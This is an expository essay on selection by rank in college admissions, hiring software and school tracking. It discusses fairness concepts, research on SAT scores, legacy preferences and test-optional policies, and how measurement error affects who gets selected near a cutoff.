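# Selection by Rank in Schools, Credentials and Automated Hiring, and Whether It Can Be Made Fair

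## What selection by rank is and what it would mean for it to be fair

In selection by rank, a gatekeeper fills a fixed number of places by ordering the candidates on some score and taking those at the top. Schools use it to fill advanced classes, universities to fill degree courses, and employers to fill jobs. For example, a college might have 10 places on a mathematics course and 100 applicants. The applicants all sit the same exam, and the examiners give each a mark out of 100. The admissions office ranks the applicants by mark and admits the top 10. This year the tenth applicant has 71 marks and the eleventh has 70.

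The procedure has three steps, scoring, sorting and cutting, and each loses some information. Scoring reduces years of schoolwork to a number. Sorting keeps only the order of the numbers, so neighbours in the ranking are one position apart whether their marks differ by one or by twenty. Cutting keeps only whether an applicant reached the cutoff, the score or position below which the college refuses candidates. With the cutoff at 71, applicants with 98 and 71 get the same offer, and applicants with 70 and 12 get the same refusal. The number of places and the marks of that year's applicants determined the cutoff, so nobody at the college chose 71.

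### Fixed places and pass marks

Unlike selection by rank, a driving test gives a license to anyone who drives well enough, however many others pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* separates competitive opportunities, such as jobs, where one person's success means another's failure, from non-competitive ones, such as eligibility for unemployment benefit.

With a pass mark of 70, the college admits any applicant who scores 70 or more, whereas with ten places it admits her only if fewer than ten others scored higher (leaving ties aside), so her result also depends on the other 99 marks. If the applicant on 70 had scored two more marks, she would have taken the tenth place from the applicant on 71, whose own work had not changed. If all 100 had gained five marks, the cutoff would have risen to 76 and the same ten people would have got in. Under a pass mark,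 her two extra marks would not have affected anyone else's result, and five more marks for everyone would have let in all those who had scored between 65 and 69. Outsiders can easily confuse the two systems, because a published "entry score" can look like a pass mark when it is only last year's cutoff.

Economists and philosophers call what the college hands out a positional good. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term in 1976 without quite defining it. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs Hirsch's meaning as a scarce good in fixed or nearly fixed supply. For example, if three attractive jobs are open, they go to the three applicants with the highest-ranked qualifications. Most philosophers now follow Adam Swift and Harry Brighouse (2004), who in *More on Positional Goods* call a good positional when its absolute value to its holder depends on the holder's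 place in the distribution. A looser definition covers both uses by calling a good positional when its value to its holder depends on how many others have it or rank above the holder. The college course fits both uses because its places are few and, according to *Positional Goods and Social Equality* (Cass 2023), a degree is a better means to employment when other people are less qualified and a worse one when they are more qualified.

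Few goods are purely positional. A graduate can enjoy algebra just as much when others know it too, and Cass points out that being better educated than others helps people get jobs only because employers happen to hire that way. The contest is also not strictly zero-sum. Tyssedal notes that a nearly fixed supply can still grow a little, so the college might find room for an eleventh student. Hirsch worried that such contests end up worse than zero-sum. As more people enter the competition and stay in education longer, each has to spend more time and money to reach a job that once required less. The college still admits ten students even if all 100 applicants pay for an extra year of preparation.

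### Schools, credentials and software

The 100 applicants have already been through other selections. Many will have been tracked at school, which means being placed in different schools, classes or courses by prior attainment or judged ability. The usual reason for tracking is that teachers can pitch a lesson better to a narrower range of pupils. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the worry that prejudice about who is good at a subject may send some groups disproportionately into classes with weaker teaching, which would reduce their job prospects long before they apply for a job.

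The ten successful applicants leave with a credential, such as a degree, certificate or grade, that later gatekeepers accept as evidence of ability. Employers can rely on credentials instead of testing everybody again, and Jackson-Cole and Goldmeier, in *Meritocracy*, treat them as the ordinary proof of merit. Credentials also let the result of one contest affect the next. The ten get three or four years of teaching that makes them better mathematicians, as well as a certificate, and then compete for jobs against some of the ninety. The legal scholar Joseph Fishkin uses the term "bottleneck" for a structure in which many later opportunities depend on one early success.

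Software now does much of the scoring and sorting. Yuan, Stoyanovich and Dasgupta (2022), in *Rankers, Rankees, & Rankings*, describe two kinds of automated ranker. One computes a weighted sum of a candidate's attributes, using fixed weights, and the other learns from data how to order people. Job candidates usually can't see or change the ranker, and a small change in how it processes applications can drop someone from the employer's short list. Even a simple weighted sum may produce the reverse of what the hiring manager intended within some subset of the candidates.

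### What people mean by a fair selection

Suppose 50 of the college's applicants come from well-funded schools that coach pupils for the exam, the other 50 come from schools that do not, and the top ten contains eight from the coached group and two from the rest. An applicant who missed out says the selection was unfair. This complaint could mean at least six things, and a good answer to one may not answer another. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon makes a similar point about inequality in general in the lecture *Equality of Opportunity*. Someone who has less than others can ask whether there is good reason to have an institution that produces such differences, whether the process was fair, and whether it was wrong that they lacked the qualifications to do better, and an adequate defense has to answer all three questions.

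The complaint may be that the college did not apply the same rules to everyone, for example because an admissions officer let in a cousin or told only some schools about the exam. Philosophers would call this a breach of formal equality of opportunity, which in its fuller versions requires reasonable publicity and rules out nepotism and direct discrimination. On the facts given, the college has done nothing wrong in this respect.

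If an exam doesn't measure what matters, somebody has to say what does. Scanlon denies that talent in itself deserves a reward. He argues that selecting on ability makes sense because putting able people in a position produces the benefits that justify having it, and that where a role needs no special skill, fairness might call for drawing lots. The right criteria therefore depend on the position's purpose, so a medical school may count an applicant's willingness to work in rural areas if those areas lack doctors. A score can also accurately predict something that should not decide who is selected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an unprejudiced restaurant owner with racist customers. A waiter from a despised minority would bring in less repeat business, so hiring on a correct forecast of business lets the customers' racism decide who gets the job.

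A closely related demand is that equally able people get equal treatment. A score that is right on average may not meet this demand, because its errors can fall more heavily on some people than on others. The demand also applies when the score can't distinguish between candidates. If a gatekeeper has more fully qualified candidates than places and picks only the friends of people in power, competent people fill every post and the institution's purpose does not suffer. The choice still seems objectionable, and Scanlon allows that there may be a separate claim to fair treatment that the argument from purpose does not capture. He says he is unsure how much work selectors owe each application once the burden of extra care outweighs its benefit.

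Another complaint is about differences between groups. The selection rate, the share of a group's candidates who get a place, is 16 percent for the coached applicants and 4 percent for the others. Some people find a gap like that unfair in itself. The political theorist Anne Phillips defends using equal outcomes between groups to judge whether individuals had equal opportunities. Computer scientists have turned group comparisons into formal measures, which *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) connects to political philosophy. A further argument concerns the later effects of selection. People judge who can do a job partly by whom they have seen doing it, so Scanlon thinks that preferring capable candidates from a long-excluded group can be legitimate for a time, if it actually changes those beliefs.

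The applicant may instead object to what happened before the exam. In Bernard Williams's standard illustration, from 1962, a society gives great prestige to its warriors, who once came only from wealthy families. After a reform, anyone may compete in a test of physical strength, but the wealthy still take every place because the rest of the population is too undernourished to be strong. The test is open to all, and strength is relevant to fighting. The result still violates John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, which requires that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it have the same prospects whatever class they come from. It is harder to decide how far back in people's lives opportunities must be equalized. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the example, the society feeds its poor children and gives them sword lessons at school,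 and rich parents respond by hiring private tutors. Rawls conceded that his principle can only be met imperfectly as long as families exist. Luck egalitarians go further and also object to advantages from inborn talent, because nobody chooses their talents.

Finally, a person can accept the exam and the schooling and still object to how much depends on the result. The political philosopher Lesley Jacobs called this concern stakes fairness. Brown (2015), in *Principles of stakes fairness in sport*, breaks it into how a contest divides its prizes, how far its result affects other contests, and how much competitors have to risk. Golf's major championships have a cutoff somewhat like the college's. Players who miss the cut after two rounds get no prize money, while those who make it share the purse by rank. Brown also suggests that prizes can be unfair when they are out of proportion to performance,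 and at the college one mark in a hundred can decide whether an applicant gets a place on a degree course. Critics of Jacobs complain that the idea is vague about how widely the benefits must spread. Jacobs answered that an ideal only has to set limits for policy. Brown does not think that is enough, and offers ten principles for sport alone.

### One college, several verdicts

The college can meet one of these demands while failing the others. Suppose coaching adds six marks on the exam without making anyone better at mathematics. Two applicants who would finish the course at the same level then score 74 and 68, and only the coached one gets in. The college has held both to the same rules, but it has measured them badly and treated equals unequally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls what applicants gain from such coaching "surface qualifications," and argues that selection on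 merit, properly applied, may itself require a more accurate test.

Suppose the college finds one, and the top ten changes to six and four. Equally able applicants now get equal treatment. The selection rates still differ, at 12 percent and 8 percent, because the well-funded schools also taught more mathematics and their pupils are better prepared. The college could then reserve five places for each group. That would bring both rates to 10 percent, but the sixth-best applicant from the well-funded schools would lose a place to someone with a lower score on a test that everyone accepts as accurate. A quota like this gives up some selection on merit to bring people's chances of success closer together, and it does not supply the missing years of teaching. Under all three arrangements the college refuses ninety people, and how bad that is for them depends largely on things the admissions office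 does not control, such as whether another college nearby offers the same course.

Equal results can also come from bad rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary society in which employers discriminate against members of every racial group, but the effects balance out, so everyone has the same overall chance of a good position. Most people would still object to the way these employers hire.

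### The word "meritocracy"

A society that fills its best positions by contests of ability is commonly called a meritocracy, a word that began as an insult. Its earliest known use is by the sociologist Alan Fox, in the magazine *Socialist Commentary* in May 1956. Littler (2013), in *Meritocracy as Plutocracy*, reprints the passage, which describes a society that sifts out the gifted, the ambitious and the ruthless, helps them into positions of dominance, and then pays them "a fat bonus thrown in for good measure." Fox wrote that building better sieves had never been the vision of socialism. The sociologist Michael Young made the word famous with a satire, *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958), in which merit is intelligence plus effort and a pompous narrator looks back from 2034 on the making of a new caste system based on IQ. In a mock footnote, the narrator calls the origin of "this unpleasant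 term" obscure and traces it to small journals attached to the Labour Party, a description that roughly fits *Socialist Commentary*. Young (2001), in *Down with meritocracy*, nevertheless claimed to have coined the word, and complained that Tony Blair had adopted it and missed the warning. The Wordorigins entry *meritocracy* (2019) corrects Young's claim using the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which cites Fox. By the 1970s the American sociologist Daniel Bell was using the term with approval, and it is now usually meant as praise, though recent critics have returned to the older sense.

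Young's narrator remarks that "every selection of one is a rejection of many," and a college with ten places and 100 applicants must reject 90. Defenders of ranking can say that somebody has to choose, and that an open contest is better than the family ties and bribes which, as Jackson-Cole and Goldmeier acknowledge, meritocracy promised to replace. Critics can say that the contest mostly certifies advantages people already had. The question is whether better scores, fairness rules, audits and legal duties can make selection by rank fair, or whether fairness also requires changing the schooling that comes before it, the number of places, and how much of a person's later life depends on the result.

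## What a score measures and what a cutoff does with its errors

A better exam can remove only part of richer applicants' advantage. At the imaginary college with ten places, it would remove the six marks that came from coaching but not the difference in preparation.

### How advantage gets into a score

The law professor Daniel Markovits thinks preparation matters far more than trickery. He notes in The Chronicle of Higher Education (2019) that elite American public schools easily spend twice the average per student, and elite private high schools about six times. He also gives figures for the SAT, one of the two standard entrance exams for American colleges. In 2016, about 15,000 students with a parent who held a graduate degree scored above 750 on its reading test, compared with fewer than 100 students whose parents had not finished high school. The difference in the groups' sizes is hardly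 enough to explain a ratio of 150 to one. Markovits concludes that colleges cannot make the contest fair by admitting more outsiders while spending on children stays so unequal.

Other parts of an application can misstate an applicant's ability. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020) cites research showing that referees write weaker letters for women and other under-represented groups, and that application essays track household income more closely than SAT scores do. It also reports that 78 percent of high-income students use a test preparation service, against 8 percent of lower-income students. Parents can bargain over school grades, too. Walter Kimbrough, then president of Dillard University, recalled in *The Chronicle of Higher Education* that a classmate overtook him in their high school's final ranking after the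 classmate's parents argued for some grade changes.

College grades offer a partial check on whether the SAT itself understates poorer students' talent. If it did, they should get better grades than richer classmates with the same score. Four Dartmouth College professors examined this at their president's request in *Report From Working Group on the Role of Standardized Test Scores* (Cascio, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2024). They counted students as less advantaged if they were the first in their family to go to college, lived in a neighborhood with below-median income or came from a high school in a deprived area. At any given SAT score, these students got slightly lower first-year grades than the others, so the SAT does not seem to underpredict their grades at Dartmouth. It could still understate their talent, because whatever held them back at school, such as weak teaching or the need to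 earn money, may still hold them back in their first year.

A college could also try to predict things other than first-year grades. In the same *Chronicle* collection, the philosopher Agnes Callard distinguishes selectors who act as judges, rewarding what someone has done, from those who act as talent scouts, looking for whoever will do most with the place. College admission mixes the two. An applicant with poor early marks and a brilliant final year may appeal to a scout but not to a judge, and improving the exam won't settle which of them is right. Companies that train hiring software on past employees make a similar choice when they decide which employees count as successes.

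### Income, alumni parents and athletes

Selectors can also add preferences on top of the score. In *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2023) measured how much these preferences help rich applicants to the "Ivy-Plus" colleges (the eight Ivy League universities plus Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago). They linked admissions records to test scores and federal tax returns, and compared applicants with the same scores. Applicants from the richest 1 percent of families (incomes above $611,000) were 58 percent more likely to get in than applicants from middle-class families (incomes of $91,000 to $114,000). At the highly selective public universities in the study, family income made almost no difference to an applicant's chances.

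An average Ivy-Plus class of 1,650 had 261 students from families in the top 1 percent. It would have had 93 if children from these families had attended at the same rate as middle-class students with equal scores. Chetty and colleagues attributed 52 of the 168 extra students to preferences for legacies (the children of alumni), 35 to higher ratings for things like extracurricular activities and leadership, and 27 to athletic recruitment. The other 54 were there because rich students applied and accepted offers more often.

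Chetty and colleagues found that legacy applicants, the children of alumni, were four times as likely as other applicants with comparable test scores to get into the college a parent had attended, but only slightly more likely to get into other Ivy-Plus colleges. This suggests that strengths missed by test scores explain little of their advantage. The non-academic ratings depended heavily on the applicant's school. Among non-legacy applicants with the same test scores, demographics and parental income, those from non-religious private high schools were twice as likely to get in as those from public high schools in affluent neighborhoods, although their academic ratings were no better.

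The applicants who received these preferences, including legacies, athletes and those with high non-academic ratings, were no more likely than comparable applicants to reach the top 1 percent of earners, an elite graduate school or a prestigious firm, whereas test scores and academic ratings predicted these outcomes well. A college may still have good reasons to consider the rest of the file. Klasik (2025), in *College Admissions*, a review of the research, reports that policies based on academic factors alone admit students who earn less in the long run. A college may also want a rower or an oboist for reasons unrelated to later salary.

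Court records show the same preferences at Harvard. Students for Fair Admissions sued the college over its treatment of Asian American applicants, and the case made public a great deal of information about 166,727 applications. Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom (2020) used it in *Legacy and Athlete Preferences at Harvard* to study recruited athletes, legacies, children of staff and applicants on the "dean's interest list," which includes relatives of donors and possible donors. Harvard admitted 5.5 percent of applicants outside these groups, 42 percent of white applicants on the dean's list and more than 86 percent of recruited athletes in every racial group. Its staff rated academic strength from 1 (best) to 5. Among applicants rated 4, Harvard admitted 0.02 percent of those outside these groups and over 79 percent of recruited athletes.

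Among the students Harvard admitted, the favored ones were weaker than the others on most ratings, which suggests that Harvard held them to a lower standard. Harvard's best defense of the non-athletes is that favored applicants had better ratings, on average, than ordinary applicants. Over 43 percent of the white students admitted were in a favored category, compared with less than 16 percent of the African American, Asian American or Hispanic students. Arcidiacono and colleagues estimate that Harvard would have rejected about three-quarters of those white students without the preference. They also estimate that a white applicant with a 10 percent chance of admission would have had five times that chance as a legacy, and more than seven times that chance on the dean's list. Arcidiacono was an expert witness for the plaintiff and Kinsler was a consultant to it, but the plaintiff did not fund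 the paper.

The advantage that legacies and athletes have in admission to Harvard has grown with competition for places. Over 18 years, applications from other students rose while those from legacies and athletes stayed flat, but legacies and athletes kept the same share of the places (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2024, *Divergent: The Time Path of Legacy and Athlete Admissions at Harvard*).

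The two sides' experts disagreed most about a different score, the "personal rating" that Harvard's staff gave for qualities such as character and leadership. Asian American applicants got lower personal ratings than white applicants on average. To judge whether Harvard treated equally qualified applicants equally, one must first decide whether this rating is a qualification. Harvard's expert, the economist David Card, argued in his rebuttal report in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* that the rating was an important factor in admissions and that leaving it out of the model was unjustified. Arcidiacono thought that race affected the rating itself, so including it would hide some of the discrimination. *Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2022) estimates that typical Asian American applicants'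 admission rate would have been about one percentage point, or 19 percent, higher if Harvard had treated them as white. Including the personal rating in the model reduces that estimated penalty by less than half.

The experts also disagreed about whether to leave athletes, legacies and the other favored groups out of the analysis, as Arcidiacono did. The trial court found no discrimination, and an appeals court agreed, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Appeals court finds for Harvard in admissions case* (2020). In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard and ended race-conscious admission. Better statistics would not have resolved the argument about the personal rating, because the numbers would look the same whether white applicants were stronger on the qualities Harvard wanted or Harvard's staff merely thought so.

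### The dispute over test-optional admission

If the rest of the file favors the rich this much, dropping the test might make things worse. Many American colleges dropped their SAT and ACT requirements during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some became test-optional, letting applicants decide whether to submit a score, and others test-blind, ignoring scores (Weldon, 2026, *College Admissions Testing is Returning to Mixed Reactions*).

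The main argument for dropping the requirement is that it keeps some people from applying. For every ten poor students who take the SAT or ACT and score well enough for college, another five would score that well but take neither exam, according to research that Garg and colleagues cite. They also note that after the University of California, Berkeley, dropped its requirement for the GRE, a test for graduate applicants, the number of doctoral applicants from under-represented minorities rose by 42 percent, while graduate applications as a whole rose by 19 percent. In Klasik's review, colleges that make tests optional enroll, on average, more students from racial minorities and poorer families, and more women.

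Supporters of the requirement answer that a good score is the best evidence some poorer students have. Cascio and colleagues found that among Dartmouth students, SAT scores accounted for 22 percent of the variation in first-year grades, high school grades for 9 percent and the two together for 25 percent. The other three-quarters was unexplained, although SAT scores would probably explain more if Dartmouth took students with a wider range of scores.

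More surprisingly, the researchers found that applicants hid scores that would have helped them. Dartmouth judges a score against the applicant's school and neighborhood. When it required the test, a less-advantaged applicant with 1400 out of 1600 was twice as likely to get in as a more-advantaged one with the same score. But applicants see only the published range for Dartmouth students, in which 1400 looks low, and most people with such scores withheld them once the test was optional. Some had sent in their scores and then asked Dartmouth to disregard them, so the researchers could see what they had hidden. Among less-advantaged applicants with scores between 1450 and 1490, Dartmouth admitted 7.4 percent of those who disclosed the score and 2 percent of those who did not. For more-advantaged applicants, disclosure made little difference.

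The 3.7 is probably not the effect of disclosure alone, because applicants chose whether to disclose, and those who held back may have had weaker applications in other respects. Cascio and colleagues also estimate that about 1,000 less-advantaged applicants a year hid scores above 1400, but they assume that the 19 percent of hidden scores they could see were typical of the rest. Dartmouth (2024) still found the report convincing enough to restore the requirement within a week. The findings on hidden scores count against test-optional admission in particular. Applicants to a test-blind college cannot withhold a score by mistake, though the college knows less about all of them.

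Evidence from other colleges is mixed. At Dartmouth, the mix of neighborhood incomes among applicants hardly changed when the test became optional. The EDU Ledger's *Test-Optional Policies Failed to Boost Underrepresented Student Applications to Elite Colleges* describes a study with a similar result, which also found that first-generation students were less likely to submit scores at nearly every level of school grades. UC Davis' *Universities That Eliminated Admission Test Requirements Saw Gains in Student Body Diversity* reports that the university's researchers did find gains, but that these were smaller at universities that were short of money or students, or that still prioritized test scores and class rank. FutureEd's *The Impact of Test-Optional Policies on College Admissions and Enrollment* describes Anna Kye and Meng-Jia Wu's study of one moderately selective private university,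 where the policy coincided with more diverse applicants and admitted students but no change in who enrolled.

Some of the disagreement arises because people are discussing different kinds of college. Most American colleges accept most of their applicants, and according to Klasik, 11 percent of students attend the most selective ones. A college that turns few people away has little use for a finer ranking, so a test requirement mostly reduces the number of applicants. Colleges' policies roughly follow this difference. The Washington Times (2026) reported in September that all eight Ivy League universities had restored the requirement or would do so, while only 161 of 2,247 colleges nationwide, or 7 percent, required scores for the 2026–27 cycle. Julie Park, an education professor at the University of Maryland, would keep tests optional and give applicants better advice about when to submit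 scores. She accepts in *Want Diversity?* that the research is inconclusive. Better advice would address the mistake that Dartmouth's applicants made, if it reached them.

INFORMS's *New Research Finds That Dropping SAT and ACT Requirements May Improve Access* (2026) reports that when some colleges drop the test and others keep it, some qualified students stop taking it and so cannot apply to colleges that require it and would have admitted them.

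### A small gap and a high cutoff

The same difference in scores can produce a mild or a severe difference in selection, depending on where the cutoff falls. Suppose that marks at the imaginary college follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, in each group of applicants, with an average of 56 for those from well-funded schools and 50 for the rest. Both groups have a standard deviation of 12 marks, so about two-thirds of each group score within 12 marks of its average. The two averages are then half a standard deviation apart, but the groups overlap a great deal, and 31 percent of the lower-scoring group score above the other group's average.

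The table shows what happens at three cutoffs. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

| Cutoff (approximate mark) | Selection rate, higher-scoring group | Selection rate, lower-scoring group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 50% | 31% | 62% |
| 71 | 10% | 3.7% | 37% |
| 84 | 1% | 0.24% | 24% |

The ratio falls because a bell curve thins out proportionally faster the further it gets from the middle. Requiring six more marks excludes some of the people who would otherwise have passed when the cutoff is near the average, and most of them when it is far out in the tail.

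So a college that cuts its places from 100 to 10 will usually look less fair by this measure, even if the exam and the applicants stay the same. The impact ratio also compares only acceptance rates. At the highest cutoff the college refuses 99 percent of one group and 99.8 percent of the other, so the refusal rates look nearly equal. A low ratio cannot by itself show that the exam is biased, because the table would be the same whether the six marks came from better teaching or from coaching in exam tricks. Real scores only roughly follow a bell curve, and the fit tends to be worst in the tails, so the bottom row is the least dependable.

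### How many of the selected belong there

Every score also contains some luck, such as a lucky guess or a bad night's sleep. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people rather than measurement error. Even with a reliability of 0.8, if 1,000 people compete for 100 places and both real ability and error follow normal distributions, only about 68 of those selected belong to the true top 100. The other 32 or so got in through luck, taking the places of people with greater real ability.

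A stricter cutoff also increases the share of people selected by mistake. With the same reliability, about 85 percent of those selected truly belong when the top half pass, but only 53 percent do when the top hundredth pass. Raising the reliability to 0.9 would increase the figure for the top tenth from 68 to about 78 percent, but more than a fifth of the places would still go to people who don't belong in the top tenth.

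Most mistakes involve people close to the cutoff. If marks have a standard deviation of 12 and a reliability of 0.8, the typical error is about five marks. An applicant who gets the last place with 71 has only about a 55 percent chance of being truly better than one who was rejected with 70. The same holds for tests that place children in school tracks, and it is one reason some people would draw lots among candidates near the cutoff.

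However, an exam can be very reliable and still measure the wrong thing. If coaching adds six marks every time an applicant sits the exam, those marks will reappear on a retest and count as a real difference between applicants.

### When one group is harder to measure

Larger errors for one group than for another are enough to produce unequal selection, even if the score is right on average for both. Garg and colleagues show how in a model where two groups have the same range of skill. A college sees several noisy signals for each applicant, such as grades, letters and a test score. It knows how noisy each signal is for each group and corrects for any bias in the average. It then estimates each applicant's skill as well as it can and admits those with the highest estimates.

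With a single signal, the best estimate is:

estimate = average + reliability × (score − average)

The less a college can trust the signal, the closer to average it assumes the applicant is. When it has several signals, it gives more weight to those with smaller errors.

For example, suppose grades and letters together have a reliability of 0.7 for applicants from schools the college knows well, and 0.4 for applicants from schools it barely knows. If the college admits 10 percent of the first group, it admits only 4.5 percent of the second, though the two groups are equally skilled. The best applicants from unfamiliar schools lose most. An applicant two standard deviations above average in true skill has a 76 percent chance of admission if the school is familiar and a 29 percent chance if it is not.

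If the college adds a test with a reliability of 0.7 for everybody, and the test's errors are unrelated to those in the rest of the file, the combined reliability rises to 0.82 for the familiar schools and 0.75 for the others. The admission rates become 10 and 9 percent. The test helps the unfamiliar schools more because the college knew so little about their applicants without it. But this assumes that everyone can take the test. If only half of the applicants from unfamiliar schools can, their admission rate as a group falls back to about 4.5 percent, which is no better than it was without the test.

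The pattern holds beyond these illustrative numbers. Garg and colleagues prove that dropping the test raises the disadvantaged group's share of places if and only if the group's access to the test is below a threshold that depends on how informative the other signals are. In simulations based on records from the University of Texas at Austin, they found realistic cases in which dropping the test improved both diversity and the skill of the admitted class, and others in which it worsened both. This seems to best explain why the evidence on test-optional admission looks so mixed.

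The model also predicts that students admitted from the poorly measured group will be less skilled on average than the other admitted students, because the college misses many of that group's best applicants. An observer who saw only their grades might mistakenly conclude that the college had favored them.

These results depend on the college allowing for the noise. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) studies a selector who ranks people on their raw scores, which reverses the result. Large errors push some ordinary candidates above a high cutoff, so the poorly measured group gets too many places. In the example without the test, its admission rate would be 17 percent against 10. Emelianov and colleagues prove that equalizing the two groups' selection rates would then raise the average quality of the people selected, so fairness between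 groups would also serve the selector's interest.

If a selector allows for the noise, therefore, two applicants with identical files get different estimates because they belong to different groups, which many people would call discrimination. But ignoring the noise rewards luck. Better information about the poorly measured group reduces both problems, provided that its members can supply it.

### Just above and just below the line

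Since luck decides so much near a cutoff, researchers can use the cutoff as a natural experiment. Pupils who barely pass an entrance exam are much like those who barely fail, so any large difference in their later results is probably an effect of the school. *The Elite Illusion* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Angrist and Pathak, 2014) applies this method, called regression discontinuity, to the public schools in Boston and New York that admit pupils by exam. It uses a "fuzzy" version, in which the cutoff can change a pupil's chance of attending without fully determining it.

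Pupils who scored just above the cutoff for the most selective schools moved from above-average schools to ones where classmates' scores were in the extreme upper tail and fewer classmates were nonwhite. Yet Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues found little effect on these pupils' test scores or on the quality of the colleges they later attended. The exceptions they report are a modest gain in high school English for minority applicants in Boston and better SAT results for a small group who applied in ninth grade. They did not think that improved learning justified the intense competition for places.

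If that is right, the 32 people in 100 who lose a place through measurement error lose less than they fear. But the study compares an exam school with a decent alternative, and it covers scores and colleges, not careers.

Research on universities finds bigger effects. Chetty and colleagues cite several studies of admission cutoffs at public universities that found large benefits from attending a more selective one. Ivy-Plus colleges have no such cutoffs, so Chetty and colleagues compared applicants admitted from a college's waiting list with those it turned away. Admission had little effect on average earnings, which is roughly consistent with the exam-school results, but it raised the chance of reaching the top 1 percent of earners. In the published version, Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2026) estimate that increase at 50 percent compared with attending an average flagship public university,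 down from 60 percent in the working paper. The chance of working at a prestigious firm almost tripled.

The gains from admission were also much larger for applicants with weaker alternatives. A Boston pupil who just missed an exam school usually still went to an above-average school, which may be why missing it did so little harm. An applicant with no good second choice has more to lose from the same one-mark error.

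## School tracking: sorting pupils by rank and what follows

Many of the college's 100 applicants went through school tracking. Unlike a college, a school system has to teach every child, so tracking determines what kind of teaching each child gets.

Some countries sort children into different schools, which researchers call between-school tracking. In Germany, Austria and the Netherlands, pupils leave primary school after four to six years for secondary schools that prepare them for university or for vocational training. The United States mostly uses within-school tracking, in which pupils attend the same school but take different classes or courses. Antonovics, Black and colleagues (2022), in *Patterns, Determinants, and Consequences of Ability Tracking*, measured this kind of tracking in Texas for grades 4 to 8 (roughly ages 9 to 14). School districts explained 9 percent of the variation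 in pupils' previous mathematics scores, schools 17 percent and classes 44 percent. Much of the sorting in Texas therefore happens inside schools, although Americans often attribute it to where families can afford to live.

Only some school tracking selects pupils strictly by rank. In one large American district, each school fills a class of 20 to 24 with its highest scorers, so a child's place depends on how the others did. Dallas puts every fifth grader above a set score on an advanced mathematics course, regardless of how other pupils scored.

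### Who decides where a child goes

In Singapore, a national exam largely decides which track a pupil enters. In Luxembourg, a school council makes a recommendation that is usually binding, while the Netherlands combines a national test with the primary teacher's advice and the family's wishes, according to *Achievement or Social Background?* (Brinkmann, Huth-Stöckle, Schunck and colleagues, 2024). German teachers recommend a school based on the child's attainment, and some states let parents overrule them. In Italy, families are free to choose the track themselves.

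When parents and teachers have discretion over placement, a child's background can affect the outcome even when marks are equal. *The Effect of School Tracking on Student Achievement and Inequality* (Terrin and Triventi, 2022) describes several ways this happens. Poorer parents may choose a vocational school for a child with good marks because the academic route looks risky, while better-off parents of a similar child aim for university. Teachers' recommendations can favor upper-class children, whose parents also push harder for the higher track. A strict exam can limit these effects, but better-off children would still have higher marks on average because they are already ahead by the end of primary school.

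Brinkmann and colleagues used 20 international assessments from 1995 to 2019 to compare how similar schoolmates were in primary and in secondary school. Early tracking made schoolmates more alike in attainment, as its supporters intend, and under many of the statistical models it also made them more alike in social background. Stricter selection on attainment made no detectable difference to either result, although one would expect it to separate children by social class less than looser selection does. Few countries track early, so a modest difference would be hard to detect.

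A 2015 California law required districts to place pupils in mathematics courses by transparent rules instead of teachers' judgment. *Accelerating Opportunity* (Dee and Huffaker, 2026) describes how the Sequoia Union High School District, in the San Francisco Bay Area, responded by placing ninth graders, who are about 14, according to their eighth-grade course and their best score from three tests. Teachers and parents could still move a pupil up, but 90 percent of the pupils the researchers checked took the course the rule indicated.

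### What changes after placement

Sequoia's lowest regular course, Algebra Readiness, covered easier material at a slower pace and did not count toward the mathematics that California's public universities require. In a typical class, 79 percent of the pupils were poor enough to qualify for free or cheaper school lunches, and half were still learning English. The classes had about 20 pupils, six fewer than the others, so pupils in a lower track do not always get less of everything.

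Tracks can also differ in their teachers. Dee and Huffaker cite research showing that novices teach a disproportionate share of lower-track classes in the United States, and that teachers often expect less of the pupils in them. Terrin and Triventi write that, until a few years ago, academic-track teachers in Germany had longer and more complete training than other teachers.

Pupils seldom move up once the courses build on one another. The usual American sequence of Algebra I, geometry, Algebra II, precalculus and calculus takes five years, but high school lasts four. A pupil who takes Algebra I in ninth grade rather than eighth therefore has to fit two courses into one year to reach calculus before graduating. Of the 98 Sequoia pupils whom Dee and Huffaker followed from Algebra Readiness, only one was taking geometry a year later. About 9 percent of those still enrolled had passed Algebra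 II by the end of twelfth grade.

### Why sorting might help or harm

Supporters of tracking argue that it lets teachers match lessons to pupils' level. Critics reply that weaker pupils lose the company of stronger ones, get a thinner curriculum, and fall further behind by the time anyone considers them for a higher track. Critics also worry that pupils will be put in the wrong track. Children develop at different speeds, so a test at age 10 predicts a pupil's eventual ability less well than one at 16, and measurement error can misplace pupils near the cutoff at any age.

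Duflo, Dupas and Kremer (2010), in *Peer Effects, Teacher Incentives, and the Impact of Tracking*, put the main arguments into one model. In simplified form:

later score = earlier score + effect of classmates + (teacher's effort × fit of the lesson) + luck

A lesson best fits pupils at the level the teacher aims at. The fit is worse for pupils further from that level, and beyond a certain distance they learn nothing from the lesson.

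If teachers taught every class the same way, tracking would help the top half of pupils, who get stronger classmates, and hurt the bottom half, who get weaker ones. If teachers adjust their lessons to the class, the effect on the bottom half depends on which pupils they would have aimed at in a mixed class. A teacher who gets more credit for top results than for progress among weaker pupils will aim above the middle, and the weakest pupils will follow little of the lesson. These pupils may gain from a separate class, even with weaker classmates, because their teacher no longer has top pupils to aim at. Separation offers them much less where teachers already concentrate on the weakest.

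### Comparisons between countries

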